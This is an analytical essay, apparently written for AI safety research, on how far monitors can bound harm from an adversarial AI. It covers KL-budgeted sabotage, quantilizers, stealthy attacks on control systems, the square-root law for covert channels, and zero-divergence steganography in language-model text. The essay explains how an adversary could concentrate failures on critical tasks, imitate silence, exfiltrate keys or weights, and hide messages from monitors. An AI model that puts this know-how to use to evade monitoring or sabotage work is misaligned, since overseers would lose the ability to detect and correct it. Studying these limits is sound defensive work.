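
If losses followed an exponential distribution with the same $1,500 average, raising that average by $10,000 would require a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats. A limit of 0.013 nats would allow an increase of only about $255.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that an outcome's mean can rise by at most √(2σ²K) if its tails are at least as light as those of a normal distribution with variance σ². This limit is √(2K) standard deviations, the same as for the failed tasks.

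Kwa and colleagues' third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result from abstract distributions to language models, if the reward depends only on the finished text. A model can produce the altered distribution exactly by adjusting its probabilities at each token, while keeping the average divergence per token as small as desired.

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how harm is distributed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the programs that score answers in RLHF. One looked light-tailed. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on random text but looked light-tailed on text from a real chat model. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. The search could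 not cover every possible string, and reward model scores are poor evidence about harm in the world. Kwa and colleagues note that some real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are known to be heavy-tailed.

Real losses have a ceiling. If the trading account holds $10 million, the basic bound applies again, and adding $10,000 to the average loss requires a total variation of at least 0.1%. An adversary would probably accept such a small risk of detection. A ceiling therefore makes the bound finite, but the bound is useful only if the ceiling is fairly low.

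### Capping the likelihood ratio

A different kind of limit bounds expected harm for every distribution, with no ceiling on harm and no assumption about tails. Suppose that no outcome is more than c times as likely under Q as under P. Each possible harm then contributes at most c times as much to the average, so the expected harm under Q is at most c times its honest value.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this idea to design an AI system called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how well they serve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying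 on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits harm without making the system hard to detect. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, and a total variation distance of 0.9, so a monitor could usually distinguish the two after a single action. In the trading example, by contrast, the adversary that makes billion-dollar losses more likely is almost undetectable, but it multiplies the probability of those losses by nearly seven trillion. An adversary that only wants to stay hidden has no reason to stay under the cap, so somebody has to build the cap into the system.

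Intermediate limits exist too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x))^α

Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α grows without bound, it approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, so a limit on it becomes a cap on that ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any order above 1, a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the mean reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, those that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. In their experiments on language models, penalising Rényi divergence of higher orders restrained extreme rewards better than penalising KL divergence.

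The probability of large trading losses falls too slowly for that theorem to apply, but the losses have a finite variance, so a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 is enough to bound the average loss. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes an inequality that bounds the new mean using the honest mean square and the chi-squared divergence, which can be converted to the Rényi divergence of order 2. By this inequality, any adversary that adds $10,000 to the average loss needs an order-2 divergence of at least 4.9 nats. The first attack in the table has an order-2 divergence of 10.7 nats and a KL divergence of 0.098 nats.

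A ratio cap limits harm only relative to the base distribution, so if that distribution already causes harm, a tenfold increase may be intolerable. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no guarantee is possible if a system might take an action the base distribution never takes, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games where the stated reward differed from the real aim. In all three, the quantilizers outperformed systems that maximised the stated reward, but they clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human players in only one.

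Repetition can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1%. The base distribution produces it once in 10²⁰ attempts. A system allowed to make each action ten times as likely could produce it once in 10¹⁰ attempts, because the factors multiply. If each action causes its own separate harm, the factors don't multiply, and the total expected harm is still at most ten times the honest value. But in the sabotage example, ten times the honest failure rate would mean 900 extra failures in 10,000 tasks, which a monitor would easily notice.

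### A machine under attack

Control engineers have worked out the trade-off between stealth and harm for physical machines. Bai and colleagues consider a machine whose state changes with its commands and with random disturbances. A controller sends the commands and receives noisy sensor readings. At each step it predicts the next reading with a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a hidden state from noisy data. The attacker replaces the commands with its own but can't alter the readings. It knows how the machine works and what commands the controller intended to send. The controller can run any detector on the readings.

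Harm here is the average squared error in predicting the machine's outputs, with each error measured relative to the normal uncertainty of that prediction. Suppose there are N outputs, and the attack has a KL divergence of at most ε nats per step. Then

error under attack ≤ normal error + N (δ(ε/N) − 1)

where δ(x) is the solution, 1 or larger, of δ = 1 + 2x + ln δ.

The formula comes from the gaps between predicted and actual readings. The attack can only increase the prediction error by also enlarging these gaps, which the controller sees. With no attack, the gaps follow a normal distribution and are independent from one step to the next. An attack that enlarges them by a given amount is hardest to detect if it keeps them normal and independent and multiplies their variance by some factor r. This uses (r − 1 − ln r)/2 nats of the detection limit per output per step. Setting that amount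 equal to ε/N and solving for r gives r = δ(ε/N).

One of Bai and colleagues' examples is a machine with two outputs. If the attacker uses 1 nat per step, δ(0.5) is 3.146 and the attack can add as much as 4.29 to the error. The normal error in these units is always less than 2, the number of outputs, so the attack can more than triple it. The bound is exact for this machine, and for any other where suitable commands can produce any desired pattern of outputs, because an attacker can choose commands that reach it. For other machines, Bai and colleagues found a gap between the bound and the best attack they could construct.

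The limit of 1 nat applies to each step, so an attack of this strength wouldn't stay hidden for long. After ten steps, the best detector's false-alarm and miss rates would add up to less than 0.1. With a total budget of 0.08 nats, the attacker could raise the average error by only about 0.008 over 10,000 steps, or about 0.0008 over a million. As with the failed tasks, the total added error grows with the square root of time.

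When the budget is small, cutting it reduces the harm by a smaller factor than the budget. At 0.01 nats per step, a hundredth of the budget in the example, the attack can still add about 0.30 to the error, a fourteenth of what it adds in the example. When the budget is large, each additional nat per step adds about 2 to the error. If the budget is zero, the attacker can't add any error.

That last result holds because the sensor data is not falsified. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, show that an attacker who falsifies the data can increase the error without changing the data's statistics. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, show that such an attacker can drive some unstable machines into an unsafe state with little risk of detection by any detector. The basic bound does not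 apply to either attack, because the harm does not show up in the data the monitor checks.

More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) derives optimal attacks on machines that run in continuous time, for attackers who fix their plan in advance and for those who adapt. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) extends the analysis to nonlinear machines. According to the same paper, KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods, which matters if an attacker needs only a few steps.

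### One act may be enough

One objection to all these bounds is that an adversary may need to succeed only once. If it can do irreversible damage in one act, detecting it a minute later is of little use.

The objection is correct, and the theorems don't contradict it. They limit expected harm, which is the probability of the act multiplied by the damage. An adversary that accepts a 20% chance of detection can have up to a 20% chance of carrying out the act, and the monitor may well detect it because the damage has happened. In the payments example, the $200,000 limit on expected loss allows a 20% chance of losing the full $1 million.

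A KL budget reduces the probability of a single disastrous act, but by less than one might hope. Suppose an honest model would accidentally cause a disaster once in a million episodes. With a budget of 0.08 nats, an adversary can raise this probability to about 1 in 100. If the honest probability is one in a trillion, the adversary can still raise it to about 1 in 260. The deliberate act becomes less than three times rarer when the accident becomes a million times rarer, because the divergence grows only logarithmically as the honest probability shrinks.

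The bounds are most reassuring when serious harm takes many acts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues for using an AI system to do research, assuming a low-stakes setting in which no small number of actions can cause an unacceptable outcome. It argues that the system makes too few errors to sabotage the research. It also considers that the remaining errors could be coordinated, so that the system fails exactly where failure does the most damage.

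The sabotage example shows how much an adversary could gain from coordination. Suppose 100 of the million tasks are critical, and the monitor knows which ones. An honest model fails about one of them. An adversary that uses its whole budget of 0.08 nats on the critical tasks can add about 0.4 failures there, compared with 40 if it spreads the budget across all the tasks. If a critical failure does 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one, those 0.4 failures equal about 400 ordinary ones, ten times the damage the adversary could do by using the same budget on the ordinary tasks. Counting failures would therefore underestimate the threat, so the bound should use the damage each failure does.

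## The square-root law for hidden messages

Limiting the risk of detection also limits how many hidden bits an adversary can send. If every hidden message slightly disturbs the reference behaviour, evidence builds up for as long as the adversary keeps sending, so a longer message must cause less disturbance per use of the channel. At a fixed risk of detection, the total number of hidden bits then grows only with the square root of the number of uses. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz et al., 2022) gives an example. If a picture can safely hide a certain number of bits, a picture with four times as many pixels can safely hide only twice as many, so each pixel carries half as much.

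Researchers call this the square-root law. It has the same cause as the square-root limit on added failures, but a hidden message also needs a receiver who can read it.

### Pictures and radio

The law has two origins. In image steganography, Andrew Ker of Oxford University suggested in 2004, after some experiments, that the amount of data that can be safely hidden in a picture grows more slowly than the picture's size. He conjectured in 2005 that it grows with the square root of the size, and proved a version of this in 2006, as Ker (2010) recounts in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) write that the law already appears in their 2005 paper.

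Ker's simplest theorem concerns a picture made of n independent black and white pixels. Suppose an ordinary pixel is white with probability 50%, and a pixel that carries hidden data is white with probability 70%. In a picture with a million pixels, the number of white ones typically varies by about 500 by chance. Each data-carrying pixel adds 0.2 white pixels on average, so 2,500 of them shift the count by 500. In a picture with 100 million pixels, chance variation is about 5,000, and it takes 25,000 data-carrying pixels to shift the count that far. If the number of data-carrying pixels grows faster than √n, a monitor that only counts white pixels will make almost no errors once n is large enough. If it grows more slowly than √n, every monitor will do little better than guessing once n is large enough.

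Real pictures are more complicated, but they show a similar pattern. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested three ways of hiding data in digital images against four detectors, and the results closely followed a square-root law.

The law for pictures limits the number of changes, but each change can carry more than one bit. If nothing corrupts the picture on its way to the receiver, the sender can encode data in which pixels it changes. A single change can be in any of a million positions in a million-pixel picture, so it can convey about 20 bits. The number of hidden bits can therefore grow as √n log n.

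The law's other origin is in radio. Military engineers had long hidden radio signals by spreading them thinly over a wide band of frequencies, but nobody had worked out how much data this could carry. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley proved that a sender can get on the order of √n bits past any monitor in n uses of a noisy channel. If the sender tries to send more, either the monitor detects it or the receiver can't read the message reliably. This limit holds even if the monitor only measures average power and doesn't know the sender's code. The sender can't get around it by sending quickly at low power and repeating whatever gets lost.

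The sender and receiver usually need a shared key, which can be longer than the message. The scheme in that paper needs a key of about √n log n bits to deliver √n hidden bits. For messages hidden in pictures, Ker reports that the key must grow at least in proportion to the hidden data for the square-root law to hold. With a shorter key, a monitor could detect even a message within the square-root limit. However, *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) shows that the sender needs no key if the monitor's channel is significantly noisier than the receiver's.

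### Why the limit is a square root

Suppose the sender adds a weak signal to Gaussian noise, the bell-curve noise of an ordinary radio channel, and let x be the signal's average power divided by that of the noise. The receiver, who has the key, can learn at most

½ ln(1 + x) ≈ x/2

nats from each use. The monitor lacks the key, so to it the signal looks like slightly louder noise. Each use adds

½ (x − ln(1 + x)) ≈ x²/4

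nats to the KL divergence. Halving the signal's power therefore halves the information but cuts the divergence to a quarter.

The same happens with most other small disturbances. KL divergence is zero when there is no disturbance and can never be negative, so its curve has its minimum there. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so the divergence at first grows only with the square of the disturbance. The information that reaches the receiver grows in proportion to the disturbance from the start.

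Over n uses the total divergence is about nx²/4. If the detection budget is δ nats, the sender can afford x = 2√(δ/n), and the receiver learns nx/2 nats, which comes to

√(nδ)

Wang and colleagues prove that, for large n, the best possible code reaches exactly this limit. They assume that the monitor and receiver observe the same output. The power of the noise then doesn't affect the limit, because louder noise hides a proportionally stronger signal.

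With δ = 0.08, the numbers are:

| Uses | Signal power relative to noise | Hidden bits | Hidden bits per thousand uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57% | 41 | 4.1 |
| 1 million | 0.057% | 408 | 0.41 |
| 100 million | 0.0057% | 4,080 | 0.041 |

In every row, the best monitor's false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 0.84. If the sender kept the second row's signal strength for 100 million uses, it would deliver about 40,800 bits. But the divergence would reach 8 nats, and the best monitor's error rates would add up to less than 0.05.

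The law widens the gap between leaking a cryptographic key and leaking a model's weights, because the number of uses needed grows with the square of the amount of data. With the same budget, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 390,000 uses, and leaking a terabyte of weights takes about 4 × 10²⁶.

El-Arsh and colleagues found that existing methods for hiding data in pictures embed considerably more than their own theoretical limit allows. One reason they give is that the limit assumes the best possible detector, while earlier studies used weaker ones.

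### When the sender can imitate silence

The square-root law holds only if sending a message has to disturb what the monitor sees. Wang and colleagues give an exact condition for this. Their sender transmits an "off" symbol whenever it has no message. Because of noise, each symbol, including "off", produces a distribution of outputs. A message has to cause a disturbance exactly when no mixture of the other symbols produces the same distribution as "off".

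If such a mixture exists, the sender can build its messages from those symbols in those proportions. The divergence then stays at zero however long the sender continues, so the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to n even with a detection budget of zero. The rate per use is the highest mutual information among the mixtures that match silence.

If no mixture of the other symbols matches the normal output, a sender that uses them for a fixed share of the time shifts the average output by a fixed amount, so the divergence grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds any budget. To stay within its budget, the sender must use the other symbols more rarely as n grows, which again limits the length of the hidden message to the order of the square root of n.

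Wang and colleagues illustrate the condition with two channels. In one, the sender can transmit 0 or 1, silence means transmitting 0, and noise flips some of the bits. If it flips 11% of them, the monitor sees about 110,000 ones in a million silent uses, with a standard deviation of about 313. Each 1 the sender transmits raises the expected number of ones, and the sender has no other symbol to offset the increase. With a budget of 0.08 nats, the sender can transmit only about 160 ones in a million uses, which carry about 380 hidden bits.

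The other channel also flips 11% of the bits, but the sender can transmit 1, −1 or nothing. When the sender transmits nothing, the output is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A message with equal numbers of 1s and −1s looks exactly like this to the monitor. The sender can therefore hide about 500,000 bits in a million uses, as many as the channel could carry if nobody were watching.

Less noise can make hiding harder. If the 0-or-1 channel flips only 0.1% of the bits, it can carry almost one bit per use when nothing has to be hidden. But the limit on hidden bits in a million uses falls to about 130, because stray ones are rare and each extra one is easier to notice. Wang and colleagues found that hiding is easiest when the channel flips 8.3% of the bits.

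Both channels can come from the same radio signal, depending on how the equipment rounds it. If the record shows only the sign of each reading, silence and an even mix of positive and negative pulses both look like a series of coin tosses. Recording the strength of each reading as well would reveal the pulses. A monitor that simplifies its data too much can thus let a sender hide messages at a constant rate, rather than being held to the square-root limit.

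In *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026) work out how often a sender can imitate silence. Imitation becomes easier when the sender has more symbols than there are outputs the monitor can tell apart. If there are only two possible outputs, the sender can imitate silence when one of its other symbols makes the first output at least as likely as silence does, and another makes it no more likely than silence does.

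The sabotage example, with its honest failure rate of 1%, fits this rule if the adversary uses the pattern of failures to signal to a receiver. If the adversary can only switch to a careless mode that fails 2% of the time, the square-root law applies, and a budget of 0.08 nats allows about 22 hidden bits in a million tasks. If it also has a careful mode that fails 0.5% of the time, it can keep the failure rate at exactly 1% by using the careful mode for two thirds of the tasks and the careless mode for the rest. It can then send about 3,400 bits in a million tasks without any risk of detection.

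With Gaussian noise, a sender that transmits nothing between messages can never meet the condition, because any signal adds power. But if the transmitter doesn't have to be off between messages, the sender can transmit random noise whenever it has no message, so that its real messages don't stand out. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that does this without slowing the real messages.

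A sender who hides data in pictures has the further advantage of seeing each picture before changing it. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), this can raise the limit from the square root to a constant rate, even if the monitor knows the distribution of pictures exactly. But the sender has to know that distribution too, so *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers perfect hiding in real pictures unlikely. Hiding messages in text may be easier, because a language model computes the probability of every word it might write, and some schemes use these probabilities to hide messages without disturbing the distribution of the text.

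The square-root law does not hold for every method of hiding data, although El-Arsh and colleagues describe it that way. Che and colleagues recommend taking it "with a pinch of salt" because some well-studied models of steganography allow a constant rate. They attribute the difference mainly to disagreement about which methods are realistic.

### When the monitor doesn't know the time

The results so far assume that the monitor knows when any message would be sent. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) drops that assumption. It divides time into T slots of n channel uses each, and the sender secretly picks one slot for its message.

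The monitor then has to check every slot, and some slots without a message will be loud by chance. Among 1,000 slots of pure noise, the loudest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and among a million it is about 4.9 above. The monitor has to set a higher threshold to avoid constant false alarms, which lets the sender use a stronger signal. The limit on hidden bits rises from the order of √n to the order of √(n log T), though never above the order of n.

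This gain is small. Going from 1,000 slots to a million increases the limit by a factor of only about 1.4. A constant rate would require the number of slots to grow exponentially with n. If each slot had 1,000 uses, 2ⁿ slots would be a 302-digit number. Keeping the time secret mainly helps a sender that has to be brief. A sender that can spread its message over all 1,000 slots can already send about 32 times as many bits under the ordinary square-root law as it could in a single slot.

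### When the monitor has extra information

A monitor may also know more than the basic model assumes. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) consider a hidden signal added to a public transmission. The monitor has all the information it could physically obtain, including the protocol, the timing and its own calibration data. It uses this to predict the public transmission, subtracts the prediction from what it receives, and tests the remainder for the hidden signal.

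The remainder contains noise from the monitor's equipment and any error in its prediction. If their combined variance is σ₀² and the variance of the receiver's noise is σ_B², the sender can hide

(σ₀² / σ_B²) √(nδ)

nats. If the two variances are equal, this is the earlier limit of 408 bits for a million uses. If prediction errors double the variance of the monitor's remainder, the limit doubles to 816. Better information therefore reduces the number of hidden bits, but the number still grows with the square root of n.

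A sender that knows when the monitor's predictions are poor can send a stronger signal at those times. Ahmadi and colleagues find that when the variance of the remainder changes over time, the best plan is to make the signal's power proportional to the square of that variance. The sender should therefore use four times as much power when the variance is twice as high.

These results hold only if the monitor knows how large its remaining uncertainty is. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude the case where it doesn't, and note that hidden messages might grow in proportion to n in that case.

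### When the monitor doesn't know the noise level

The square-root limit may no longer hold when the monitor is unsure of the noise level. Che and colleagues show that the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to n if the channel's noise level is drawn at random once from a known range and then stays fixed.

Suppose the monitor knows only that the noise power is between 1.00 and 1.10, with every value equally likely, and the sender adds a signal of power 0.01. After enough readings the monitor can measure the total power very precisely, but if it measures 1.06, it can't tell whether that is noise of 1.06 or noise of 1.05 plus the signal. Only a total above 1.10 proves that somebody is sending, which happens in 10% of cases when the sender is transmitting. The best monitor's false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 0.9, and listening longer doesn't reduce them. At this signal strength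 the sender can deliver about 6,500 bits in a million uses and 650,000 in 100 million, compared with 408 and 4,080 under the square-root law.

How strong a signal the sender can risk depends on how the analysis treats uncertainty about the noise. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) criticises earlier work for assuming that the noise always has the value that is worst for the monitor. In the example, if the noise is 1.00, a signal of power 0.10 brings the total to 1.10, which is still within the normal range. If the noise is any higher, the same signal pushes the total out of the range and reveals the sender. Averaged over all noise levels, a signal of 0.10 is almost certain to be detected, while a signal of 0.01 is fairly safe. A constant rate is still possible, but it is much lower than the worst-case assumption implies.

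*Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that random changes in noise power also allow a constant rate, because the monitor has no steady baseline for comparison. A friendly jammer, a transmitter that helps the sender by emitting noise of varying strength, can produce such changes deliberately. ZivariFard and colleagues connect this to the imitation condition. When the noise level is uncertain, the signal the monitor receives during silence follows a mixture of several distributions, which the sender may be able to reproduce.

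Uncertainty can hurt the sender too. If it doesn't know how quiet the monitor's equipment might be, it can't tell how faint its signal has to be. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved in their original paper that the number of bits it can hide must then grow more slowly than √n. Knowing a lower bound on the monitor's noise removes this problem, and they suggest using the thermal noise of the best available receiver as that bound.

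The monitor can defend itself by measuring the noise when it knows nobody is sending. In the example, a million readings would determine the noise power to within about 0.14%. If the noise then stayed the same, the monitor would almost always catch a signal of power 0.01 within another million uses. A 1% drift in the noise power would hide the signal again, just as a drifting failure rate can hide sabotage.

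## When hidden messages leave no statistical trace

A language model makes random choices, so a sender who controls those choices can replace them with a hidden message. If the message looks random too, every possible text keeps exactly its usual probability, and no test on the text can detect the message better than guessing. The number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square root.

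Suppose a model has written "They live in a" and is equally likely to continue with "big" or "large". An honest program picks one at random. A sender can hide one bit of a message in this choice by using a secret random bit from a key it shares with the receiver. If the key bit is 0, "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, and if the key bit is 1, the meanings swap. The receiver uses the key to read the message. Whatever the message is, the monitor sees each word half the time, just as it would with the honest program. Its false-alarm and miss rates therefore add up to exactly 1, even if it knows the method and has guessed the message.

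### The entropy ceiling

The receiver learns the message only from the text, and a text can't convey more information than its entropy. A sender that doesn't need to avoid detection could write random tokens, which convey up to 16.6 bits each if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A perfectly undetectable sender has to produce every text with its usual probability, so it can convey at most the entropy of the model's normal output.

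If a model writes 500 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit per token, they can carry at most 500 hidden bits on average, enough for about 62 letters at 8 bits each. The limit is the same if 100 of the tokens have 5 bits each and the other 400 have none. If the output is fully deterministic, the limit is zero, because any change made to send a message would produce text that an honest model would never write.

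One existing method nearly reaches this ceiling. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) hid 128-bit messages in text generated by three older open models. On GPT-2, its method used 99.98% of the available entropy with zero KL divergence from the model's own distribution. Earlier zero-divergence methods used between 39% and 97%. Programs trained to detect the hidden messages were correct about half the time, as were three human judges.

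GPT-2 has unusually high entropy, however. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many equally likely next tokens would give the same entropy as a model's actual output. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the entropy per token in bits. Their results, together with Yan and Murawaki's figure for GPT-2, give these ceilings:

| Model and text | Entropy per token (bits) | Most hidden bits in 500 tokens |
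|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continuing web pages | 5.9 | 2,900 |
| An open model before instruction tuning, stories | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| The same model after tuning, stories | 1.1 | 560 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, science and mathematics questions | 0.36 | 180 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the same questions | 0.30 | 150 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the last two used a lower temperature and all but the first left out the least likely tokens. None of these is a leading model of late 2026, and outsiders usually can't see the full probabilities they would need to measure one. Still, the trend toward lower entropy is fairly clear. Yang and colleagues found that tuning a model to follow instructions typically cuts the number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) lists the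 low entropy of modern models as another limit on how much they can hide.

The ceiling also depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that unexpected content in the input raises the entropy of what follows, so an accomplice who chooses the prompts may be able to raise the ceiling.

Reasoning models partly make up for their low entropy per token by writing a lot. At 0.3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning could carry 3,000 bits, enough for eleven 256-bit cryptographic keys. A terabyte of weights would still take about 27 trillion tokens to transmit.

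### Pairing messages with texts

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that a scheme is perfectly undetectable if and only if it pairs messages with texts according to a coupling, which is a joint distribution that leaves the separate distributions of messages and texts unchanged. The theorem assumes that the key has already turned the messages into uniformly random bits.

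Suppose the model continues "She ordered a cup of" with "coffee" half the time and with "tea" and "cocoa" a quarter of the time each. Two masked bits have four equally likely values. One coupling pairs two of these values with "coffee", one with "tea" and one with "cocoa". The receiver learns both bits from "tea" or "cocoa" and one bit of information from "coffee", which leaves two possible values. On average it learns 1.5 bits, which equals the entropy of the word. Another coupling, which picks the word independently of the message, is just as undetectable but conveys no information.

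A second theorem says which couplings are best. The information conveyed is

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S)

where X is the masked message and S is the text. The coupling can't change the first two terms, so the sender conveys the most by making the joint entropy H(X,S) as small as possible. In the example, H(X) is 2 bits and H(S) is 1.5. The joint entropy is 2 bits for the good coupling and 3.5 for the useless one.

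Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard for large problems, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one of these approximations to hide messages in text, speech and images produced by generative models. The measured divergence was about the size of the computer's rounding errors, many orders of magnitude below that of three earlier methods.

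### When the monitor alters the text

So far the sender has written the whole text and the monitor has only watched. Wang and Moulin drop both assumptions in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. The sender may have to start from somebody else's text and change only a limited part of it. The monitor may also alter a limited part of the text before passing it on, to disrupt any hidden message. The text that leaves the sender must still have exactly the reference distribution. Wang and Moulin assume that this distribution is known and that the symbols are independent, and work out how many hidden bits per symbol can survive the most damaging alterations allowed.

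With two equally likely symbols, a sender who writes the whole text and a monitor that may alter a fraction D of it, the capacity per symbol is

1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Suppose a long document has many places where "big" and "large" are equally likely, or some other pair of words is. For every thousand such places, the most hidden bits that can get through are:

| Sender | Passive monitor | Monitor swaps 11% of the words |
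|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole text | 1,000 | 500 |
| May change 10% of an existing text | 469 | 127 |

The monitor can bring all four numbers to zero without detecting anything, by choosing each word again with a coin toss. This swaps half of the words on average.

In this example, a perfectly hidden message can carry as many bits as a watermark, which only has to survive the monitor's alterations. Wang and Moulin prove this for cases where all symbols are equally likely and the measure of damage treats them all alike. For other distributions, hiding the message perfectly may reduce the number of bits it can carry.

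### Why the square-root law doesn't apply

At 0.3 bits per token, a million tokens can hide 300,000 bits with no risk of detection. Under the square-root law, a million uses of a Gaussian channel could hide only 408 bits, even with some risk of detection allowed (a budget of 0.08 nats).

The two results concern different senders. The square-root law applies to senders who can't avoid disturbing what the monitor sees. A sender who controls a language model's random choices can hide a message without changing anything the monitor can measure, because text with no hidden message is random in the same way.

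The models that Che and colleagues compare fit this explanation. In one of them, a radio model by Hou and Kramer, an honest transmitter is already sending a signal, and the rate is constant.

A sender who matches the distribution only approximately can hide much less. Yan and Murawaki also tested arithmetic coding, an older method that closely approximates GPT-2's probabilities. Its divergence averaged about 0.002 bits per token, so a budget of one bit would last for roughly 500 tokens, which could hide some 3,000 bits. Another method, Meteor, averaged 0.042 bits per token and would use up the same budget in 24 tokens, after hiding about 100 bits. To continue within the budget, the sender would have to use a shrinking share of the tokens, and the square-root law would apply again.

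To send hidden messages at a constant rate with no risk of detection, a sender must therefore know the reference distribution exactly, control the random choices, share a key with the receiver and deliver the text unaltered, and any of these conditions can fail.

### Not knowing the reference distribution

A sender doesn't always need to know the distribution of the text used to hide a message. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, point out that when two different symbols come independently from the same source, both orders are equally likely, however common each symbol is. The sender can therefore use the order to encode a bit without leaving a statistical trace. They extend this idea to any source in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. As the text gets longer, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the source's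 entropy, which is the maximum possible.

Human writing doesn't have such a limited memory. Ryabko and Ryabko also prove that for some very complex sources, any scheme with a constant rate needs a description that grows exponentially with the length of the text. They think natural language is probably such a source. This gives some protection against messages hidden in human writing, but very little against messages hidden in a model's output, because the model's weights completely describe its distribution and a compromised server has them.

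Detection also depends on what the monitor expects to see. If a scheme perfectly reproduces a model's output distribution, its text is exactly as far from human writing, in total variation, as the model's ordinary text is. A monitor that expects letters from a person may therefore notice that a machine wrote them, while one that expects output from that model will notice nothing.

Plausible text can still be detectable. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, built a scheme whose output falls within the range of probabilities that a language model gives to real Reddit posts. But on average, the model gives the disguised texts a lower probability than the originals hidden in them. One reason is that the scheme chooses the most likely word too rarely. After a sentence about the Gallic wars that ends in "Gaius Julius", the model Llama 3 8B gives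 "Caesar" a probability of over 95%, while the scheme would write it only about 40% of the time. A single word like that adds at least one bit to the divergence between the scheme's output and the model's. Norelli and Bronstein don't claim perfect security, and they regard formal models of it as unrealistic because these assume that someone can know exactly how probable any text is.

The monitor may not know the reference distribution either. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that establishing one for a model's written reasoning is circular, because the monitor would have to know which examples contain hidden messages before it could collect innocent ones. Reasoning also varies a lot between models, and odd wording may be a harmless result of training.

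Anwar and colleagues suggest looking at what the receiver does with the text. Suppose a piece of reasoning raises the receiver's score on some task from 50% to 80%, but raises the score of an equally capable model without the decoding key only from 50% to 55%. They call the difference between the two gains, 25 percentage points, the steganographic gap. It can reveal a hidden message even when the text contains no statistical trace of one, because the monitor is also observing the receiver's behaviour. But the monitor needs a model of comparable ability and a task on which the hidden information helps. A receiver that stores a stolen access key without using it would show no gap.

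### Not controlling the random choices

On a compromised server, the adversary controls the software that draws the tokens. A model working against its operators usually only computes the probabilities, and separate software makes the draw. If the model leaves the probabilities unchanged, the draw is independent of its message and can't convey it.

The model could instead change the probabilities, for instance by giving "big" a probability of 100% whenever that word encodes the right bit. With a key, each word would still appear half the time, so a monitor that reads only the text would see nothing unusual. A monitor that can also read the probabilities would see 100% where an honest model gives 50%. A smaller change is less conspicuous but conveys less information. Raising the probability of the intended word to 60% conveys only about 0.03 bits. An operator who records the seed can also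 check the draws.

A sender who cannot influence the draws might still be able to choose among finished texts. Wang and Moulin consider this infeasible for all but short messages, because each extra bit doubles the number of texts the sender has to search. Hiding 20 bits in one text would take about a million candidates.

### Hiding messages without a key

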